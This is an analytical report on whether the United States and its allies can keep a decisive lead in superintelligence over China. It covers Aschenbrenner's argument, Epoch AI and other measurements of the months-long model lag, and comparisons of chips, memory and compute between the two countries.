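# Whether a decisive lead in superintelligence can be kept against authoritarian rivals, and what keeping it would take

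## What a decisive lead would be, and where the question comes from

A handful of American companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and their closest competitors are Chinese. Many people who build or study these systems expect superintelligence to follow, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Some also expect the first country to reach it to gain enormous military and economic power. These expectations raise the strategic question of whether the United States and its allies could reach superintelligence before authoritarian states do, and stay far enough ahead for the lead to matter.

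People talked about an AI race with China before they asked whether a decisive lead could be kept. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. People who talked this way seldom made clear whether they meant market share or control of the world. Mateusz, who reviewed this history for the research group Convergence Analysis, says the talk turned to a decisive lead in 2024 and credits two essays: *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A commission that advises Congress on China then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI of general human ability.

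### From chips to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple calculating units. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an immense quantity of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. A second stage makes the model useful, largely by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

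Once a model is trained, the developer runs copies of it. Each copy uses chips whenever it works, and recent models use more than older ones did because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The computing power used for both training and running models is usually called compute. A shortage of chips therefore limits a country both when it trains a model and when it wants a million copies of that model doing research. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

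A lead depends on methods as well as chips and data. AI companies leave many of their best techniques unpublished, and these algorithmic secrets let them get more capability from the same hardware.

All this expense protects a leader only if followers have to repeat it, and often they don't have to. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run it without training anything, which makes the weights worth stealing. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and the developer can never recall. A follower can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it can't by itself push the frontier forward, but it lets a follower narrow the gap cheaply.

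### Lead, decisive advantage, preeminence

People use "lead" to mean at least three different things, and much of the argument about China goes wrong because they shift between these meanings.

A lead in months is how long the follower takes to reach a capability level the leader has already reached. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. (The capability gap is a separate quantity: how much better the leader's best model is than the follower's on the same day.)

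The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a degree of superiority, in technology and otherwise, sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Similarly, a superintelligence might be decisive against a country with no advanced AI but fall well short against one whose own models are half a year behind.

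Preeminence is a lasting position of greater power than any rival has. It does not require domination, because a preeminent country may still face rivals it cannot invade or dictate to.

A country could have the lead without the other two. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and a Chinese laboratory matches it in August. During those seven months, American programmers work faster and American spies find more holes in foreign software, but China's missiles and factories still work, and in August China gets the same tools. If the Americans have something better by then, the same thing happens again. It can repeat for years without the United States dominating anyone, or even being sure to remain the stronger country, since power depends on much besides AI models. This is roughly what has happened since 2023. But if copies of the American model did 20 years' worth of weapons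 research between January and August, the same seven-month lead might be decisive.

The early atomic monopoly is a harder case. The United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that this had been a decisive advantage which the Americans chose not to use. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. Neither claim can be tested, but the monopoly ended, so even an advantage that could have been decisive need not last. To keep it, its holder has to be willing to use it or find a way to make it last without force.

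Advocates of racing rarely discuss the wide range of advantages that fall short of a decisive lead. Mateusz describes cases where the United States could win a war with China but only with heavy losses, or could bargain from a stronger position without being able to set the terms. The American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan show that a much stronger country can still fail to get its way.

### Aschenbrenner's chain of premises

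The fullest case for seeking a large lead is still "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had been an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping superhuman AI under control. He says OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, an account Dubach repeats in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He also had a financial interest in the argument because he was raising an investment fund on the same thesis, as Kannegieter (2024) noted at the time in *AI Timelines and National Security*.

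Laid out in steps, with one premise that Aschenbrenner treats more as an aside, the argument runs like this:

1. Superintelligence will be militarily decisive. Billions of automated scientists would squeeze decades of weapons development into a few years, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would suffice even to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent (the Gulf War of 1991 is his model). If AI-run research speeds up sharply enough, he thinks a few months might do. This is a forecast, and the boldest in the chain.
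2. China can compete. Some of this is fact, or was in 2024: China could make chips that Aschenbrenner reckoned two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and in a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The rest is forecast. He expects the Communist Party to "wake up", outbuild the United States, and steal the algorithms or the weights themselves.
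3. A tight race is unsafe. A government two months ahead would not dare to pause and check that it could control its own systems. One with two years in hand could afford to stop for six months. This is a forecast about how governments behave under fear, and about how hard superhuman AI will be to control.
4. No treaty will hold, because a cheat who sprinted ahead for a few months could win everything. Also a forecast. The conclusion depends on it heavily: if both sides could verifiably slow down together, safety would not require that either of them be far in front.
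5. It would be far worse for a dictatorship to hold this power than for democracies to hold it. This is the value judgement, with a forecast folded in, namely that robot police and soldiers would free a ruler from the risk of coups and revolts. Aschenbrenner rests it less on the merit of Western values than on doubt about anyone's. Free societies can discover that they were wrong.

He concludes from these that an alliance of democracies needs a "healthy lead", which he puts at about two years, and should spend part of it on safety. Once the alliance has clearly won, he thinks it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

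The claim that China can compete looks stronger now than it did in 2024, when Aschenbrenner himself ranked Chinese models with the second tier of American laboratories. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model which the start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, ranked third on an independent index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Good models from Chinese companies are weaker evidence for the other half of the premise, a state effort to reach superintelligence first. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, AI was one of many priorities for the Communist Party, which was more interested in particular applications than in anything like world domination. Mateusz also warned that an American crash programme might create the race it was meant to win.

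Kannegieter disputed the timing instead. He argued that language models could not reason, that training data would run short, and that AI able to do most knowledge work by 2027 was therefore unlikely. Much of this has held up poorly. Within a year of his article, models from Google and OpenAI were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. But his point that dates drive policy still holds. A government that believes the contest will be over in three years can justify steps that would look reckless if it expected the contest to last ten.

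A more serious difficulty than any of these is that the argument needs China to be strong enough to be dangerous but weak enough to be held two years back. On Epoch AI's figures, the gap between 2023 and 2025 never exceeded 14 months and averaged less than a third of what Aschenbrenner calls healthy. His answer is security. He believed that American algorithmic secrets, if nobody stole them, could within a few years be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. So the United States would have to create the "healthy lead" in his argument, because it did not already have one.

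One can also accept every forecast on the list and still reject the conclusion. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could confer a decisive advantage from three others: that American possession of it would be good, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying is the best policy even after rivals react. Public debate is mostly about the last claim, and participants tend to accept the other three without examining them.

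### Why "authoritarian rivals" means China

Aschenbrenner writes of authoritarian powers in the plural, but only one of them, China, has laboratories near the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, with one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts are rough. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, the chart covers only selected places, and the institute's web summary gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Still, nothing else suggests that the counts miss a third contender, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race".

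Kiselev (2026) rules out Russia, the obvious candidate for an authoritarian rival, in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*. War, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have put Russia further behind technologically, and GigaChat, the model of the state-owned bank Sber, is a niche product sold largely to the Russian state. Kiselev's deeper explanation is that states where a small circle holds all the power are bound to stagnate technologically, though China fits this theory poorly.

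Russia does have access to other people's work. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* describes tests that traced the models of two large Russian companies to Qwen, the open-weight family from China's Alibaba, and GigaChat's developers admitted to taking inspiration from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Iran also relies mainly on adapted open-source models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. In his essay, Aschenbrenner fears that North Korea would steal the weights of a superintelligence and use copies to work on biological weapons.

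The smaller authoritarian states matter as recipients of models built elsewhere. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing weights, these states trail the American frontier by roughly as much as China does, plus the time it takes to adapt a downloaded model. A successful theft of an American frontier model's weights would cut that lag to almost nothing, although a poor country would still lack the chips to run many copies.

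### What would have to be true

For an American or allied lead both to last and to matter, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The leader is really ahead, in what its models can do as well as in test scores.
2. Its advantage in chips, electricity and talent persists, and export controls (legal limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines to named countries) hold the rival back more than they spur it to build its own.
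3. The rival can't close the gap cheaply through distillation and imitation.
4. The leader keeps its weights and algorithmic secrets out of the hands of spies.
5. When AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, the head start grows or at least does not shrink.
6. Better models turn into military and economic strength before the rival catches up. A country that wanted its lead only as time for safety work could do without this.
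7. The rival does not cancel the lead by sabotage, by attack, or by a crash programme that the lead itself provoked.
8. The leader keeps control of its own systems, and has enough months in hand to spend some on doing so.
9. Before the lead runs out, the leader turns it into some arrangement that outlasts it.

All nine conditions have to hold, and if each had a 90 percent chance independently of the rest, that would happen about 39 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure is about 13 percent. But the conditions are not independent, and some make others less likely. Very fast AI-run research would probably make it easier to convert a lead into power, but would also give a frightened rival more reason to strike and the leader less time to make sure it can trust its own machines.

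## How large the lead is and how it is measured

In 2026, researchers estimated that Chinese and open-weight models lagged the frontier by anywhere from three to about ten months. Most of them studied the same few dozen models. Their estimates differed mainly because they used different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower had caught up.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because it can't distinguish between models that all get nearly everything right or almost nothing right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI used to estimate an average lag of seven months, therefore combines many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time.

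scaling01 describes the mechanics. Each model has one unknown, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

and Epoch fits all the values of C, D and s together, so that the predictions come as close as possible to the scores on record. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link them. Epoch pins the scale at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

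Epoch AI converted the lead from points to months by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last time the leading American model had scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

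In May 2026 Epoch AI made a similar calculation comparing open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States, though Alibaba keeps some of its larger models closed and a few American companies publish weights. Between January and May the open models trailed by four months on average, and by 8 points.

Those two numbers don't seem to fit together. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months. (At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, it would have taken 16.)

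Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treated near-ties. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch randomly resampled its data many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat an older closed one in at least 5 percent of these reruns, so a model could count even if it was probably still worse. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is about what one would expect from rounding and from comparing a straight line with models that arrive in jumps. The gap in points is also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent range of 7 to 11 points converts to between six months and a little over nine.

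The four-month figure is rather generous to the follower, because it measures the lead from the most recent frontier model the follower might plausibly have matched. Six or seven months is a better estimate of how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

Both figures are backward-looking. For strategy, it is more useful to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and the two lags are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026. By extending the trend of Chinese models, scaling01 projected that one would match it in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. The backward-looking lag on the same trend lines was six months.

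### The other measurements

Several other groups have measured the gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compared the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October result from a separate index for hacking. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, tracked models on a fixed set of tests; his results appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Stanford HAI used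 Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models, ECI | 4 months, 8 points |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Top American and Chinese models, Arena votes | 2.7 percent |
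| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, fixed tests | 93 days |

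CAISI estimates the lead at eight months and Epoch AI's average is four, but their results for DeepSeek V4 Pro agree. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier, and on Epoch's scale V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's average is shorter partly because of the tie rule and partly because V4 Pro was not the best open model that April. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, both scored nearly two points higher.

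The disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek is more serious. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek had picked the benchmarks for that comparison, while CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public mathematics contest, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but other benchmarks also show a wider gap on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to 10 months behind on the private ones.

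The simplest explanation is that developers train towards tests they can see. This needn't involve cheating, since a company that practises on problems like those in a famous benchmark will improve faster on that benchmark than on other tasks. American companies do this too, but the evidence suggests that open-weight developers do it more. Private tests therefore favour an estimate of the general lag in the first half of 2026 that is nearer eight months than four.

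### Why Stanford could call the gap "effectively closed"

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", based on the 2.7 percent in the table, from March 2026. Arena turns votes into ratings using the same system as chess. The zero point in that system is arbitrary, so a percentage means very little, and the gap is better measured in rating points. The leading models then had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time.

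That margin is small enough that ordinary users would barely notice which country's model they were talking to. But most questions people type into a chat website don't need a frontier model. If someone wants a polite letter to a landlord, both models will write a good one, and the vote will depend on tone or layout. Two models can therefore be nearly tied on Arena even when one is much better at a week's worth of programming.

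Epoch's scores for the same month look very different. GPT-5.4 Pro, the American leader, scored 158.6, and Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model for most of March, scored 148.2. The gap of about ten points equals almost nine months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

People also disagree about whether the lead is growing or shrinking because they measure from different dates. *How far behind are open models?* found the gap at its smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so anyone who measures from then will see the United States pull away. In hacking, AISI found that the gap shrank, from six to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to four to seven months by mid-2026. Epoch AI's average gap for open models barely changed, from three months and about 7 points in its October 2025 study to four months and 8 points the following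 May.

### The rise and fall of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model yet, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that within hours it topped Arena's coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took the news as proof that the United States should not slow its companies down with regulation.

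Moonshot's own results were impressive but selective. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of these benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or serious mathematics. Early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from February (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro from March (158.6), so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind at its release. Fable 5's lead of about 5 points gives a similar estimate of 4.4 months, at 14 points a year. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed six months after allowing for the model doing better on tests than in use.

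The gap was wider in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so the results compare the models' capabilities, not what the public could get from them.

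The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that by mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's list, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Neither rank is a good guide to the lead, because a rank shows how many models are ahead but not how far ahead they are. A company that releases three strong models in a summer can push a rival down three places. In July Kimi K3 was close enough to the top to alarm people, but it was still four or five months behind.

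### November and December 2026

The autumn figures seem to show the American lead widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. According to Mozilla, the best open model was only three points behind the leader at the start of September.

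But Artificial Analysis changed the index between the two measurements. It added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one. The increase from three points to 18 therefore reflects both a stronger American model and different tests, and the totals alone don't show how much is due to each. Tom's Hardware's suggestion that the lag might reach nine months is a forecast that assumes tighter American rules on chips and copying will slow Chinese companies.

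Raschka avoided the problem by freezing the tests, and got a lag of 93 days. Fable 5.2 still clearly led Kimi K3.1 Pro on the frozen version, by 368 to 337, but Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level only three months before. His method tends to produce short lags because it matches each open model with a closed one that scored the same or higher. The result also depends heavily on the date of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and had grown to 93 by 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Any lag counted this way grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so an average over several months is more informative than a single figure from release week.

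Epoch's October result for the lag in hacking, six to seven months, doesn't depend on Artificial Analysis. Neither does its September test on photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, in which open models were about seven months behind. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research had earlier put the lag in hacking at 5.7 months. These results suggest it is more likely that the frozen index overstates the Chinese models' abilities than that the other measures understate them.

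### What the scores leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch and 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index, higher than any model a Chinese company had released by mid-August. Counting from February instead of the launch adds six weeks to any estimate of how long China needs to match it. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the public figures understate the American lead only if American companies hold theirs back for longer. American companies have had reason to do so in 2026, because their models' powerful hacking abilities are a concern and the rules on release are unsettled.

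Chinese models are ahead on price. In July, Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gave Artificial Analysis's average cost per task as $2.75 for Fable, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model. For a business with a million routine documents to process, a model eight months behind at a seventieth of the price is the better choice. But a cheap model can still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips to run, and Mozilla recommends 64 or more. In a contest between states, the number of copies each side can run may matter more than the price customers pay.

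Average scores are most misleading for long tasks. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 had matched American models four months old on short hacking exercises, but on this test it matched one nearly seven months old. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, so two models that look almost the same on a test of single steps can get very different results. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 32 steps in a row about 72 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will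 finish about 19 percent of the time.

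## Computing power and the other inputs: what each side has and can make

The American advantage is larger in compute than in anything else that goes into AI. Published estimates of the compute advantage range from 7:1 to about 50:1, mostly because they count different things.

### Seven, nine or sixteen to one

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing the peak number of simple calculations a chip can do each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so it can mislead. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 for running a finished model.

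According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch AI counts chips by location, so a Malaysian data centre counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents all of it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the ratio at 9 to 1 for the AI compute each country could use for research, business or war. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives a similar estimate, between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

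The 16-to-1 figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argues for tighter export controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that the figure compares the computing power of the top American laboratories with that of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. It can't be a ratio between whole countries. IFP credits China with 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the United States would need 74 million. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the whole world had 20 million early in the year, and that Nvidia, the largest seller, will add 23 million over the year.

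The largest ratios compare production in a single year. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if no American chips reached China by sale or smuggling. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, says the United States makes about 50 times as much compute as China.

| Ratio | Source | What it counts |
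|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | Epoch AI | Chips supplied since 2022, by location |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | AI compute of each country |
| 16 to 1 | IFP, in ChinaTalk | Compute of the leading laboratories, rented chips included |
| 21–49 to 1 | Institute for Progress | Chips produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling |

The gap in chips owned is much smaller than the gap in chips made because China gets so much of its compute from American designs. Of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in IFP's inventory for 2026, Chinese companies use about one million through foreign data centres, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Smuggled chips make up another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That leaves roughly 2.7 million that China made or legally imported. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million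 rented abroad and about 65 percent on American-designed chips. That forecast predates the November 2026 American rule restricting such rentals.

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a firm count of China's computing power. In early 2026 two writers for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated it separately and compared results only afterwards. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the supply and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes about 900,000 of Chinese make, 460,000 legally imported, 450,000 smuggled and a little over a million rented.

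Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated China's stock from demand. He calculated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. He allowed for idle time, added 128,000 for training and got 558,000. He assumed that only 20 percent of the whole stock is in use at any moment, which also put the total at 2.8 million.

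Corvino's estimate is too uncertain for the agreement to be very reassuring. He thought the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. He also seems to have allowed for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already included some. Dividing only the chips in use by 20 percent gives about half his total. Zakaria's range is the better guide to early 2026. IFP's figure for the whole year is higher, which fits a stock that was growing fast.

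### Why China makes few advanced chips

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times to get fine detail. This is slow and expensive, and each extra exposure risks spoiling the wafer. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, in the 7-nanometre class, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

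SMIC also has to discard more of the chips it makes than TSMC does. The share of chips that work, called the yield, falls exponentially with chip area because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that lets 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips working. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres is 26 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, has responded by making them smaller. Its 2025 model joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, joins two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch's example, that change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

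Memory is the tightest limit at present. An AI chip sits idle whenever data reaches it too slowly, so the best ones have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States banned their sale to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, now makes HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. But Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable.

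Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, and on average each does nearly seven times as much as one of Huawei's. That gives Nvidia 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 880,000, less than 4 percent as much. Even at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6 percent. Other Chinese companies also make chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* counts about a million from Alibaba and Baidu this year and 300,000 from Cambricon. But at the conversion rates ChinaTalk used in the spring, an Alibaba chip had only about a fifth of the compute of Huawei's best at the time,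 so these companies add less compute than their chip numbers imply.

### How fast this is changing

Chinese memory production is growing quickly. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that CXMT will increase the number of HBM wafers it starts each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. On those estimates, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026.

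Nvidia offsets much of Huawei's gain from this by getting more compute from each gigabyte. Its advantage over Huawei in compute per gigabyte rises from 2.7 times to about nine over the same period. Multiplying the two factors gives a gap of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM to work with. Epoch AI also tried a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than Nvidia makes now.

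Some forecasts are more bullish. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry analysts Futurum, predicts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI chips by 2027 or 2028, citing in part Huawei's AI chip revenue, which reached $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with Huawei's own expectations. At that rate, revenue would be about $19 billion a year, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects $12 billion for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The bank UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. This may well happen, but China could reach that share partly by buying fewer American chips.

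In the autumn, Huawei said that the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei plans to close the gap by stacking layers of circuitry on top of each other, but it won't do so in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to.

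### Turning a ratio into months

A compute advantage of 16 to 1 doesn't make a model 16 times better or put its maker 16 years ahead. Converting the ratio into a lead in years requires knowing how fast effective compute is growing. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so it grows when a laboratory gets more chips and when it finds ways to do more with them.

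Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when its own growth has made up the ratio, so that g to the power t equals R. Taking logarithms gives

lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

If R is 16 and g is 13, the lead is 2.77 / 2.56 = 1.08 years, or 13 months. If the follower doubles its relative compute, the ratio falls to 8 and the lead falls by only a quarter, to 2.08 / 2.56 = 0.81 years, or just under 10 months. At this rate of growth, each doubling shortens the lead by a little over three months, whether the ratio falls from 16 to 8 or from 4 to 2.

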